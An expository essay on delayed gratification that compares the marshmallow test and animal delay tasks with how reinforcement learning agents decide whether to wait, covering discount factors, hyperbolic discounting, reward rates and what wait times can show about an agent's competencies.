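# Delayed gratification in reinforcement learning agents, and how to test machine learners for cognitive competencies

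## What the test asks and the terms it needs

Delayed gratification means forgoing a smaller reward available now for a larger or preferred one later. Psychologists at Stanford University began testing preschool children for it in the late 1960s. Biologists adapted the tests for other species, and computer scientists now set similar problems for artificial agents. Many of these are reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Because they are built to maximise reward, it is unclear whether waiting for a larger reward shows the ability that people credit to a child who waits.

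The answer depends partly on which abilities people attribute to the child. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) defines self-control as the capacity to suppress immediate drives in favour of delayed rewards, and treats delayed gratification as one measure of it. *Self-control* (Suter, Radford and Houston, 2026) reports a common view among biologists that this capacity combines planning, which the subject needs to judge whether the later reward is worth the wait, with inhibitory control, which it needs to resist the reward within reach. A program that waits might have both abilities, only one, or neither.

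### The marshmallow procedure

Mischel, Ebbesen and Zeiss (1972) described the best-known version of the test in *Cognitive and Attentional Mechanisms in Delay of Gratification*. In a room at the university's nursery school, an experimenter taught a child of about four and a half to ring a desk bell to bring the experimenter straight back. The experimenter then showed the child a marshmallow and a pretzel stick and asked which the child would rather eat. Before leaving, the experimenter explained that the child could have the chosen treat by waiting for the experimenter to return unprompted, or could ring the bell at any time and get only the other treat. The researchers dropped four children who could not answer three questions checking that they understood the rule, and measured how long each remaining child stayed alone before ringing. Later versions often set one marshmallow against two,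 and in most of them the experimenter came back after 15 minutes if the child had not rung, according to Shoda, Mischel and Peake (1990), in *Predicting Adolescent Cognitive and Self-Regulatory Competencies From Preschool Delay of Gratification*.

Some details of this design are easy to overlook when testing a machine. Shoda and colleagues explain that the researchers chose pairs of treats close enough in value to put the child in conflict between stopping and continuing to wait. A child who did not want the treats would have had no temptation to resist. The instructions did not specify how long the wait would be. Mischel and colleagues considered the wait itself frustrating, because the child wants something and cannot yet have it, and they designed their experiments to find out which thoughts and activities make waiting easier or harder.

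### Delay choice and delay maintenance

Tests of delayed gratification now come in two main kinds. In a delay choice, the subject chooses once between the sooner and the later reward and cannot change its mind. For example, an animal might press one key for a small portion of food at once or another for a large portion after a delay. In delay maintenance, the subject can take the smaller reward at any moment of the wait. The marshmallow test is of this kind because the child can ring a bell to end the wait, and *Waiting for the better reward* (2021) classifies it this way. *The effect of reward value on the performance of long-tailed macaques* calls the first kind "commitment choice" and the second "sustained choice".

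Researchers commonly use two kinds of task to test delay maintenance in animals. In an accumulation task, food builds up piece by piece within the animal's reach until it starts to eat, and then the supply stops. In an exchange task, the animal receives a small or less preferred piece of food and can trade it for something better if it still has the piece, uneaten, when the delay ends. Miller and colleagues suggest that the exchange task may be harder because the animal already possesses what it has to give up.

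The usual score is the wait time, which can mean either the longest delay a subject tolerates or the delay at which it picks the two rewards equally often. As Suter and colleagues describe it, experimenters find the second by lengthening the delay until the animal consistently prefers the small reward, then shortening and lengthening it until the animal has no preference. The two measures are not directly comparable, because the first may reflect a single exceptional trial, while the second is a kind of average.

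Delay maintenance is a stricter test of self-control than delay choice. Addessi and Paglieri (2013), in *Delay choice versus delay maintenance*, treat choosing the delayed reward and sustaining that decision as two components of delaying gratification, and a delay choice task tests only the first. The animal cannot change its choice after the key press, so one that would have given in two seconds later still gets the large portion. In delay maintenance, the subject must keep declining the small reward throughout the wait. Paglieri and Addessi (2013) write in *The hybrid delay task* that choosing to wait does not entail being able to wait. Their task combines the two procedures. The monkey first chooses, and if it chooses the delayed reward, it must then wait through the delay with food in reach.

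The two procedures have the same rewards and delays, as Suter and colleagues point out for animals, so an agent that calculated perfectly and never made mistakes could treat them alike. Most learning agents do make mistakes, which makes holding out harder than choosing once. Suppose that an agent takes the smaller reward by mistake in one decision out of a hundred. In a delay choice it makes a single decision and goes wrong in 1% of trials. If it has to hold out for a hundred steps, and can make the same mistake at each of them, it reaches the end in only about 37% of trials (0.99 to the power of 100). The added difficulty here comes from unreliable behaviour and not from temptation, so even the stricter procedure does not isolate self-control in a machine.

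### The parts of a reinforcement learning agent

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the field as a class of methods for tasks that require a sequence of decisions. The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture from a simulated camera, and picks an action, such as moving a leg. The environment changes in response, and the agent gets a new observation and a reward, which is a number that can be positive or negative. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one complete run of these steps. In many problems it has a natural end, such as when a robot reaches its goal or falls over (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

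A delay task fits this scheme easily. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) presents a set of simulated tasks for an embodied agent, which senses and acts through a body located in a space. In one task, a small piece of green food lies in front of the agent and a larger piece of yellow food sits on a slowly sinking pillar. The agent has to learn to leave the green food alone until the yellow food has come down, which takes longer at higher difficulty settings. Since the green food stays available throughout, this is delay maintenance. A single picture shows where the pillar is but not how fast it is moving, so the agent may also lack information it needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent that cannot observe the full state of its environment may need some form of memory.

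An agent typically starts with a policy that is little better than random. During training it acts, collects rewards, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In Murphy's basic formulation, the agent is meant to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the whole episode. In testing, researchers usually stop these adjustments and record what the finished policy does. They can use situations the agent met in training, or they can run a held-out test, which uses situations that were absent from training. Researchers learn more from the held-out test, because success in familiar situations may be only a practised response.

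The difference between training and testing hardly matters in the marshmallow test, because the child hears the rule once and then either waits or rings the bell. An agent without language cannot be told the rule. *Psychlab* (2018), which describes a simulated psychology laboratory for such agents, explains that they have to learn the task through reward, as monkeys do in laboratory experiments. They also learn slowly, in a way the paper compares to how people form habits. By the time researchers test an agent, it may have collected both the small and the large reward many times.

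The discount factor, written γ (gamma), also affects whether an agent waits. It is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of a reward by it for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a smaller factor makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards, while a larger one gives more weight to later rewards. The designer normally sets the factor before training starts, so two otherwise identical agents can differ in patience because they were given different values. We can predict when each will wait by calculating the discounted rewards.

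A reward maximiser need not be greedy, because reinforcement learning works with the total reward over an episode. An agent that grabs the small treat when the large one was worth the wait does badly by that standard. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses the marshmallow test to argue against defining intelligence as the maximisation of external reward, on the grounds that such a definition would overrate greedy agents, which take as much as they can at every stage, and would undervalue planning. That is a fair objection to scoring an agent one step at a time, and the paper goes on to consider scoring after the outcome instead.

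So for such an agent, waiting can simply be the way to maximise reward. Nothing in the scheme of observation, action and reward plainly corresponds to the frustration that Mischel and colleagues considered central to the child's problem. The agent's wait times cannot show whether it needs anything like inhibitory control or only an accurate estimate of which option yields more reward, because that depends on how it produces the behaviour.

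### Competency and performance

A competency is an underlying ability that would show across many tasks that require it. Performance is what a subject does on a particular task. Researchers infer competency from the performance they observe, and the inference can be wrong. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) warns that tests designed for people may suit AI systems badly, leading researchers to credit these systems with abilities they lack or deny them abilities they have. It recommends borrowing methods from the study of animal behaviour, where researchers have worked on the same problem for decades.

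A slow agent can score well on a test of delayed gratification without being patient, so scores alone can mislead. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) describes a video game called Flower, in which flowers grow more valuable with time, so the best strategy is to let them mature and then collect them all. An untrained agent does rather well because it is clumsy and takes so long to reach the flowers that they have time to grow. With training, the agent becomes quicker, collects the flowers while they are still seeds, and scores worse. Some planning programs also did better than the trained agent, probably because they too were bad at collecting.

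The opposite error is to see a short wait and conclude that the subject could not have waited longer. Suter and colleagues give an example with figures based on an experiment with common marmosets, which are small monkeys. The large reward contains 3,900 joules of energy and takes 18 seconds to eat. The small one contains 1,300 joules and takes 8 seconds. If we ignore the energy the animal burns, the small reward provides 162.5 joules per second. The large reward provides more than that only if the delay is shorter than 6 seconds, because the time spent waiting counts too. After a 6-second delay, its 3,900 joules are spread over 24 seconds, which is also 162.5 joules per second. With a longer delay, a marmoset gets energy faster by taking the small reward. A marmoset that gives up after 7 seconds may therefore be able to wait for a minute but have no reason to.

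A test can also fail to engage the ability it is meant to measure. Shoda and colleagues argued that children need no special strategy to wait when the treats are out of sight, so differences in waiting might then reflect how much each child wanted the treat. They expected wait times with the treats in view to be a better indication of a child's ability to cope with the conflict. Their argument concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. Miller and colleagues consider the construct validity of self-control tasks unsettled even for animals. The rules for inferring competency from waiting need separate treatment.

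### Superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition is hard to check because it requires comparing the intellect with people on tasks where the comparison is fair, and because "virtually all domains" covers far more than anyone could examine, including abilities for which no good test exists.

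Someone who doubts such a claim therefore has to test the system in particular domains. A system that scores well in mathematics or programming may still be unable to plan over a long period, or to stick to a decision when an easier option is repeatedly available. Tests of particular abilities can check these one at a time. Each result is limited evidence about the claim, because a failure may be one of the exceptions that the word "virtually" allows, and a success covers only one of very many domains.

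Delayed gratification is an obvious candidate for such a test. Miller and colleagues describe self-control as underlying decision-making, planning for the future and goal-directed behaviour, all of which one would expect of a superintelligent system. The procedure is simple, and researchers have used food-based versions on species from ants to humans, whose results can be compared with a machine's. It also works for systems without a body. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) adapts it to language models, programs that produce text, by having the model choose at every step between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The adaptation keeps the structure of the choice but leaves out any doubt about whether the reward will arrive, the child's family and social surroundings, and the experience of waiting alone in a room with tempting food.

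## When a reward-maximising learner will wait

Whether a reinforcement learning agent should wait depends partly on the discount factor, which the designer chooses, and on the rewards and the delay, which the task fixes. Together these determine which option is worth more to the agent, and in some tasks that is the small reward. The agent may still fail to take the better option, either because it never discovered it in training or because it makes a mistake.

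### The waiting rule

Most reinforcement learning agents aim to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards after discounting. If the agent receives r₀ now, r₁ after one step, r₂ after two steps and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the agent can have 1 unit now or 3 units after d steps, and nothing else follows. The first option has a return of 1 and the second a return of 3γ^d, so the agent should wait if 3γ^d exceeds 1, which means d < ln 3 / (−ln γ). The longest worthwhile delay is about 10 steps when γ is 0.9, 109 steps when it is 0.99, and 1,098 steps when it is 0.999. The table gives the limits for other sizes of the later reward.

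| Discount factor | Limit for 2 units | Limit for 3 units | Limit for 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 10 steps | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 109 steps | 229 steps |
| 0.999 | 692 steps | 1,098 steps | 2,301 steps |

The designer's choice of γ affects how long the agent will wait far more than the size of the later reward does. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by about ten, while raising the later reward from 3 units to 10 only about doubles it.

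However, a larger γ does not always favour the later reward. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, work through two small examples. In the first, the agent chooses between 10 units now and a jackpot of 200 units four steps later. With γ at 0.4, the jackpot is discounted to 5.12 and the agent takes the 10 units. With γ at 0.5, it is discounted to 12.5 and the agent waits for the jackpot. In the second, the agent chooses between the 10 units and a gain of 50 one step later, followed by a loss of 50 a step after that. Agents with γ between 0.3 and 0.7 choose the 50. At 0.8 and above, the loss weighs almost as much as the gain, so the agent takes the 10 units, which would look like impatience to someone who saw only the 10 and the gain of 50.

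The rule also implies that, in delay maintenance, waiting that is worthwhile at the start becomes more worthwhile as the remaining delay shrinks. With γ at 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, the discounted value of the 3 units is 1.10 at the start and 1.82 halfway through. An agent that knows the delay and calculates correctly will therefore either take the small reward at once or wait to the end. An agent that gives up halfway has acted by mistake, has learned the wrong values, or cannot tell how much of the delay has passed.

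One justification for discounting future rewards is risk. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, show that discounting by γ is equivalent to not discounting but facing a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 behaves as if it had a 1% chance of dying at each step. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end and makes learning more stable. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, consider discounting problematic where nothing in the environment justifies it. A delay test in which the larger reward always arrives is such an environment.

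### Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal

People, monkeys, rats and pigeons seem to discount delayed rewards hyperbolically rather than by a constant factor. Fedus and colleagues cite a large body of experiments in which discounting follows the formula V = A/(1 + kD), where A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, and k sets how steeply the value V falls. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves the value, but the tenth removes only one eleventh of what is left. Exponential discounting, which uses γ, removes the same fraction at every step.

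This difference allows preferences to reverse. With k = 1, 2 units now are worth 2, and 3 units in 3 steps are worth 3/4, or 0.75, so the learner prefers the smaller reward. If we put both off by 10 steps, the 2 units are worth 2/11, or 0.18, and the 3 units are worth 3/14, or 0.21, so the preference switches to the larger reward. The two are equal when the smaller reward is 5 steps away. Under exponential discounting the order never changes, because an added delay multiplies both values by the same number. An exponential discounter prefers the 3 units if its γ is above about 0.87 and the 2 units if it is below.

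Preference reversal requires both rewards to be delayed at first. It could explain why an agent that sets out for distant food turns aside when it passes a smaller piece on the way, but not why a subject starts to wait beside a treat and then gives in, at least if the subject knows the delay. The treat stays equally close while the larger reward gets closer, so hyperbolic discounting also favours finishing a wait that was worth starting.

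Building a learner that discounts hyperbolically is awkward. Most learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the next reward plus γ times the value of the situation after it. Because γ is the same at every step, the agent can improve its estimates one step at a time without keeping track of when it started. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, argue that this method fails for structural reasons when discounting is not exponential, and propose replacing it with a method from control theory.

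Fedus and colleagues kept the standard method and combined many exponential discounters. Averaging γ^(kt) over all values of γ from 0 to 1 gives exactly 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic curve. Their agent learned separate values for a limited number of discount factors and took a weighted sum. Following the biologist Peter Sozou, they also gave a reason why an agent might discount this way. If the level of danger in the environment is unknown, each step the agent survives is evidence that the danger is low, so each later step should add less discounting. With a particular distribution of possible danger levels, the resulting discount curve is hyperbolic.

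They tested this in a simple simulated world where the agent chose among paths, with larger rewards at the end of longer ones. In testing, each episode had a hidden risk of dying at every step. When the hyperbolic agent assumed the correct distribution of risk, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the most accurate agent with a single discount factor. A single factor of 0.975 was still enough to pick the best path, so the hyperbolic agent's advantage was in valuing the other paths correctly.

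The results on the Atari video game benchmark are weaker evidence for hyperbolic choice. The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, in 14 of 19 games. But an agent that learned values for many discount factors and acted on only one did about as well. The improvement seems to have come from learning with many discount factors at once.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) object in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the agent of Fedus and colleagues uses a fixed policy. It makes the same choice in the same situation however much time has passed, while hyperbolic preferences depend on time. Their own agent takes time into account and measures every delay from the start of the episode. In the example above, an agent that measures delays from the current step prefers the 3 units when the 2 units are ten steps away, but switches to the 2 units when they are fewer than five steps away. An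 agent that measures delays from the start keeps comparing 0.18 with 0.21, so it still waits for the 3 units. Moghimi and colleagues found that their agent outperformed the fixed-policy version in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18%. They used only three training runs per game and a fifth of the usual amount of training, but the advantage remained when they also gave the other agent information about time.

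So a designer can use the same discounting curve to build either an agent that reverses its preferences or one that sticks to its first plan.

### Failing to wait when waiting pays

A learner can discover the reward for waiting only by waiting to the end at least once. Early in training its actions are close to random, so long waits are very rare. If the agent takes the small reward with probability 0.1 at each step, it reaches step 50 in about one episode in 194 (0.9^50) and step 100 in about one in 38,000.

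The odds of waiting long enough can get worse during training, because almost every episode ends with the small reward and training makes the action that collected it more likely. If the probability of taking that action rises to 0.2 per step, the agent reaches step 50 in only about one episode in 70,000. It may settle on the small reward without ever having collected the larger one, even if its discount factor is 0.999, which would justify a wait of 1,098 steps.

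An agent could in principle calculate whether learning what an uncertain option pays is worth the reward it might give up by trying it. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) analyses a choice between a safe option with a known payoff and an uncertain one that pays 1 unit each time if it is good and nothing if it is bad. One try reveals which it is. If the chance that it is good is 10%, the paper's formula implies that an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 should try it whenever the safe option pays less than 0.92 each time. The threshold falls to 0.53 when γ is 0.9, and to 0.10 when only the next reward counts. A low discount factor can thus prevent waiting in two ways, by reducing the value of the later reward and by reducing the value of finding out about it. Agents that explore by acting at random do not make this calculation, so a high discount factor does not protect them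 from failing to discover the later reward.

Even a well-trained agent can fail in testing if it sometimes acts at random. With a 1% chance per step of taking the small reward, it would complete only 37% of 100-step waits, and half of its trials would end by step 69. To succeed in 90% of trials, it would need a rate of about 0.1% per step. These errors can come from exploration, since many agents choose a random action some of the time. Samiei and colleagues started with entirely random actions and reduced the rate to 5%. If researchers kept the 5% rate during a test where one of three actions took the small reward, the agent would take it at random on about 1.7% of steps and complete only 19% of 100-step waits.

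These failures produce different behaviour. An agent that never learned about the larger reward takes the small one early in nearly every trial. If an agent learned to wait but slips at a constant rate, its survival curve, which plots the share of trials still running at each moment, falls by the same proportion at every step. The second agent is still right to attempt the wait. If it does not discount and there is only one trial, it averages 1.73 units by attempting the 100-step wait, compared with 1 unit for giving up at the start.

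### When taking the small reward is correct

The waiting rule assumes a single choice with nothing after it. Most experiments repeat the choice many times, so time spent waiting delays the next opportunity. Suppose a new trial begins 10 steps after each reward. An agent that takes 1 unit at once earns 1 unit every 10 steps, or 0.10 a step. An agent that waits 40 steps for 3 units earns 3 units every 50 steps, or 0.06 a step. The impatient agent earns more, for the same reason as the marmoset that gives up after a few seconds. With this gap between trials, waiting for 3 units earns more only if the delay is shorter than 20 steps.

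Whether an agent learns this depends on how its designer divides training into episodes. If each trial is a separate episode, the return includes nothing after the reward. An agent with γ = 0.99 then waits 40 steps for the larger reward, because the rule allows up to 109. If the trials all run within one long episode, the return also includes later trials. Taking 1 unit every 10 steps then has a discounted return of 10.5, compared with 5.1 for 3 units every 50 steps, so the same agent should take the small reward.

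Experimenters can remove the advantage of impatience with a post-reward delay, an extra pause after the small reward that makes all trials equally long. In the example, a 40-step pause would make every trial last 50 steps, so the small reward would yield 0.02 per step and the large one would still yield 0.06. An agent maximising its overall reward rate should always choose the larger reward in such an experiment, however long the delay before it (Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues, 2013, *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*), but animals often do not.

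An exponential discounter may not wait either. Since the trials are equally long, later trials start at the same time after either choice, so the choice depends only on whether 3γ^d exceeds 1. An agent with γ at 0.9 values 3 units after 40 steps at only 0.04, so it takes the small reward every time and earns a third of what it could have. Its training may still have worked perfectly, because its designer chose discounted return, not reward rate, as the objective.

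Some researchers would therefore drop the discount factor in tasks that continue indefinitely and have the agent maximise its average reward per step. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example with two loops that an agent can repeat, one of which gives more reward in the long run. A standard agent chooses the worse loop if γ is below about 0.803. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that γ has to exceed a critical value that differs between problems and that nobody can determine in advance. Even with the usual γ of 0.99, agents in the experiments of *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) scored well below the optimum on a task where average-reward methods did well.

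### Theories that derive impatience

Both γ and k describe how much a subject discounts without explaining why. Namboodiri and colleagues derive discounting from the reward rate. Their theory, TIMERR (Training-Integrated Maximized Estimation of Reinforcement Rate), is meant to describe animals and people. An ideal forager could record everything it had ever earned and choose whichever option gave the highest overall rate. TIMERR limits the record to a recent stretch of time, T, because environments change, memory is limited, and an animal cannot go without food indefinitely.

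The animal estimates its average reward rate, a, over this past window. For each option, with reward r and delay t, it then works out the rate over the past window and the coming delay together:

(aT + r) / (T + t)

It picks the option with the highest result. To compare a delayed reward with an immediate one, we can ask what immediate amount would give the same rate. The answer is

V = (r − at) / (1 + t/T)

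The term *at* is the opportunity cost, or what the animal would expect to earn elsewhere during the delay. If *a* is zero, the formula becomes the hyperbolic one with *k* = 1/*T*. In that case, a shorter memory of past rewards makes the animal more impatient.

Under the formula, waiting for 3 units is better than taking 1 unit now if the delay is shorter than 2/(a + 1/T). With a window of 100 steps and no other income, the limit is 200 steps. If the animal has been earning 0.05 units a step, the limit falls to 33 steps. With an unlimited window and an income of 0.10 units a step, it is 20 steps, which matches the limit for repeated trials above. The same subject can therefore wait much longer in poor surroundings than in rich ones.

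TIMERR may also explain why some animals take the small reward when trials are equally long. Namboodiri and colleagues suggest that animals learn the delay before a reward but do not connect the pause after it with their choice. The pause affects them only by lowering the average reward rate they remember. A computer program has no such limitation unless its designer builds one in, so an agent and an animal could make the same choice for different reasons.

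The evidence for the theory is mostly that it fits earlier findings, such as the tendency to discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. In simulations, the version with unlimited memory earned more than ten times as much as standard discounting models. The simulated environment favoured it, because accepting a tiny loss and moving on quickly to a better offer often brought more reward, and the standard models did not include opportunity cost. Namboodiri and colleagues also extend the formula to allow for risk, hunger and other influences. They say the extended version could capture almost all experimental results, but that flexibility also makes the theory harder to refute.

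Tannira and Bettencourt cover a wider range of cases with a single rule. They multiply the size of the reward at each moment by a discount function that falls with time. A learner does best to wait while the reward grows faster, in proportional terms, than the discount function falls, and to collect when the two rates become equal. For an agent with discount factor γ, the discount rate is −ln γ, or about 0.01 per step when γ is 0.99.

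In an accumulation task, a reward-maximising learner should wait until the food's proportional growth rate falls to the learner's discount rate. If the food grows by one piece per step, it doubles between steps 1 and 2 but increases by only 1% between steps 100 and 101. Its proportional growth rate at step t is 1/t, so the best time to collect is when t equals 1 divided by the discount rate. That is about step 10 for an agent with γ = 0.9 and about step 100 for one with γ = 0.99. Stopping then does not show a lack of patience, because waiting longer would lower the agent's discounted return.

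A preference can also switch without hyperbolic discounting. With a constant discount rate of 0.05, Tannira and Bettencourt calculate that a subject should prefer collecting such a reward at step 20 to collecting it at step 15, but should not prefer step 25 to step 20. The reward must grow by about 28% to make up for each 5-step delay. It grows by 33% between steps 15 and 20, but by only 25% between steps 20 and 25. They conclude that researchers who measure only wait times cannot distinguish slower growth in the reward from faster discounting.

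Tannira and Bettencourt trace discount rates to causes such as the risk of dying or of losing the reward. They note that mortality alone predicts rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals, and suggest that opportunity costs, uncertainty and the need to stay above subsistence make up much of the difference. Their argument is theoretical, with worked examples but no new experiments. One example puts the best retirement age between 62 and 67, close to actual ages in the United States, but only with a death rate lower than official tables give for people of that age. They derive waiting times throughout, but acknowledge that in most cases they took the discount function as given rather than deriving it.

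### What a wait time measures in an artificial agent

Researchers have to infer an animal's discount rate from its behaviour, but a designer sets an artificial agent's directly, through the discount factor γ. If the agent has learned the task well, its wait time largely reflects that setting, so a test that ranks agents by how long they wait may simply rank them by γ. Designers also commonly tune γ to improve the score, and when they do this on a delay task, part of the agent's performance is due to the designer's choice. Samiei and colleagues found that the best values corresponded to looking about 16 to 32 steps ahead in a foraging task, but about 128 steps in a task with a distant jackpot.

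A defender of the test can reply that the setting only determines which waits are worthwhile. The agent still has to learn the contingency, which is that leaving the small reward alone leads to the larger one. The exploration failure supports this reply, and so does an experiment by Samiei and colleagues. Their agent learned values for ten discount factors and how to weight them. In a world of four rooms, it had to reach a jackpot before the jackpot disappeared, and then collect smaller rewards. It learned to get the jackpot in every training run, including cases where a standard agent with the same discount factor failed. The first agent also combined several sets of values and trained the combination without discounting, so the two differed in more than how well they had learned the contingency. Still, the result shows that γ alone does not determine whether an agent gets a distant reward.

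The agent may not have to learn much, though. The agents in that experiment stored their values in a table, with an entry for each position, direction and action. In a delay task that never varied, such a table could be enough for an agent to learn to pass up the small reward. Researchers could test whether an agent had learned more than this by changing the rewards while keeping γ fixed. An agent with γ at 0.99 should wait 90 steps for 3 units, which are discounted to 1.21, but not for 2 units, which are discounted to 0.81. An agent that had only learned to avoid the small reward would wait in both cases. If the combinations of reward and delay were absent from training, and the agent could perceive both, switching at the right point would be evidence that it was weighing reward against delay.

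It would also help to report each wait time alongside the limit that the agent's settings imply. Suppose one agent has γ at 0.9 and waits up to 10 steps for 3 units, while another has γ at 0.999 and waits up to 100. The second agent waits ten times as long, but this is less than a tenth of its limit, whereas the first waits as long as its objective justifies.

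## Experiments with children and animals

Psychologists and biologists cannot look up a child's or an animal's discount factor, as a designer can with a program's, so they have to infer from behaviour why a subject waits. They usually do this by changing one feature of the situation and seeing whether the wait time changes.

### What lengthens or shortens a child's wait

In *Attention in Delay of Gratification*, Mischel and Ebbesen (1970) began by varying which treats 32 children at the Stanford nursery school could see while they waited. The children waited more than 11 minutes on average with both treats out of sight, but less than 6 minutes when they could see either or both. The researchers had expected a visible treat to help, because it would remind the child what the wait was for.

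In 1972, Mischel, Ebbesen and Zeiss tested how children's activities and thoughts affected how long they would wait for a treat. In the first experiment, the treats stayed in view. Children with nothing to do gave up in less than a minute on average, while those with a Slinky waited about eight and a half minutes and those encouraged to think of fun things waited about twelve. In the second experiment, sad thoughts and thoughts about the treats led to much shorter waits than fun thoughts did. In the third, the experimenter hid the treats under a cake tin, but thinking about them made waiting about as hard as seeing them did.

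An instruction lasting a few seconds could thus change the average wait more than tenfold, which makes it unlikely that wait time directly measures a fixed trait. Children may still differ in a more specific and lasting ability, such as how well they turn their attention away from a temptation without being prompted, and Mischel and his colleagues came to favour this interpretation. On this view, a long wait is little evidence of this ability in a child who had a toy to play with.

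In *Rational Snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) varied whether children had reason to trust an adult's promises. Each of 28 children first did an art project with an adult, who offered some poor materials and promised to fetch better ones. The adult brought the better materials to half of the children, but came back empty-handed and apologised to the other half. The same thing happened a second time before the child took the marshmallow test. Children who had met the reliable adult waited about 12 minutes on average, and 9 of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. The others waited about 3 minutes on average, and only 1 of the 14 lasted the full time.

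Suppose that a child values two marshmallows twice as much as one and doesn't mind waiting. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the child thinks the adult is more likely than not to keep the promise. Two broken promises could easily convince the child otherwise. Kidd and colleagues assigned the children to the groups at random, so the groups should have had similar self-control on average, and a gap of 9 minutes must come mostly from what happened beforehand. The broken promises may also have upset the children and made it harder for them to wait, so expectation alone may not explain the gap.

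The study shows that researchers who compare children's wait times need to know that the children hold similar beliefs about the reward. It does not show that the Stanford children differed mainly in trust. Most of them probably believed the promise, because before the test they had practised ringing the bell and had seen the experimenter come back each time.

Other social influences also affect how long children wait. *Delay of Gratification as Reputation Management* (Ma et al., 2020) found that children waited nearly twice as long when told their teacher would find out how long they waited. *Cultures Crossing* (Yanaoka et al., 2022) found that children in Japan waited longer for food, while children in the United States waited longer to open a wrapped gift, which matches the kinds of waiting each group practises at home. If the test measured one general ability, the same group should have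 waited longer for both rewards.

### Does early waiting predict later achievement?

The main evidence for a stable ability came from following the Stanford children into adolescence. Shoda and colleagues studied 35 children who were tested with the treats in view and without any suggested strategy. Those who had waited longer tended to score higher on the SAT, the American college admission test, with correlations of 0.42 for verbal scores and 0.57 for mathematics scores. These correlations are strong for a single test taken at about age four, but the sample was small, and the children all came from a nursery school at an elite university.

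*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) compared how long 918 children waited in a version of the test that ended after 7 minutes with their school achievement at age 15. The children came from a much more varied population than the Stanford sample. The correlation was about half as large as in the Stanford data, and controlling for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability reduced it by about another two thirds. Most of what remained depended on whether a child could wait for 20 seconds. If the test measured a graded capacity for restraint, one would expect the difference between waiting two minutes and six to matter as well.

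Doebel, Michaelson and Munakata (2020) reasonably objected to these controls in *Good Things Come to Those Who Wait*, arguing that some of the factors Watts and colleagues held constant may be part of what enables a child to wait. If good attention helps a child both to wait and to score well on an early cognitive test, controlling for that score also removes some of the effect of self-control. The smaller correlation therefore shows only that wait times add little to what researchers could already predict from a child's background and early test scores, not that the ability to wait is unimportant. Sperber and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Delay of Gratification and Adult Outcomes*, that performance on the delay test did not reliably predict how people were doing as adults.

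### Cuttlefish

Researchers cannot promise an animal a second treat, so they have to teach it that waiting is rewarded. *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues, 2021) describes teaching this to six common cuttlefish, after two others refused to take part. Each cuttlefish could approach two transparent chambers, one containing a piece of raw king prawn and the other a live grass shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer.

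A symbol on each door showed when it would open. According to ScienceAlert, a circle meant at once, a triangle meant after a delay, and a square meant never. BBC Science Focus' *Cuttlefish exercise self-control, demonstrating link between willpower and intelligence* explains that the researchers put the same type of food in both chambers during training. That way, the animals could learn the rule for each door without also having to choose between foods. Once a cuttlefish had gone for one piece, the researchers removed the other.

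In the test, the prawn was behind the open door with the circle and the shrimp behind the door with the triangle. A cuttlefish could take the prawn at any moment but would then lose the shrimp, so the test measured delay maintenance. The researchers started with a delay of 10 seconds and raised it in 10-second steps. All six animals waited for the shrimp at some delays, and *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* gives their maximum waits as 50 to 130 seconds.

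The University of Cambridge described the longest cuttlefish wait, 130 seconds, as comparable with those of large-brained animals such as chimpanzees, but this depends on the measure. The 130 seconds is the longest delay that the most patient cuttlefish tolerated. The figure of about 123 seconds that Suter and colleagues list for chimpanzees is the average delay at which five animals in a delay choice task chose both rewards equally often.

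The study also included a control in which the shrimp, the better prey, was visible behind the door with the square but always out of reach. The prawn was available as before, and the cuttlefish took it. Schnell told a reporter, according to Smithsonian Magazine, that this is what one would expect if their self-control was flexible and she had not simply trained them to wait in any context. The control also rules out the possibility that cuttlefish lose interest in prawn when they see a shrimp, in which case ignoring the prawn in the main test would have required no restraint.

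However, the control does not show how the animals produced the right behaviour. A cuttlefish might expect the shrimp behind the triangle and hold itself back until the door opened. Or it might have learned one response for the triangle and another for the square, since the square had never led to food. Either way, it would wait in the main test and eat the prawn in the control.

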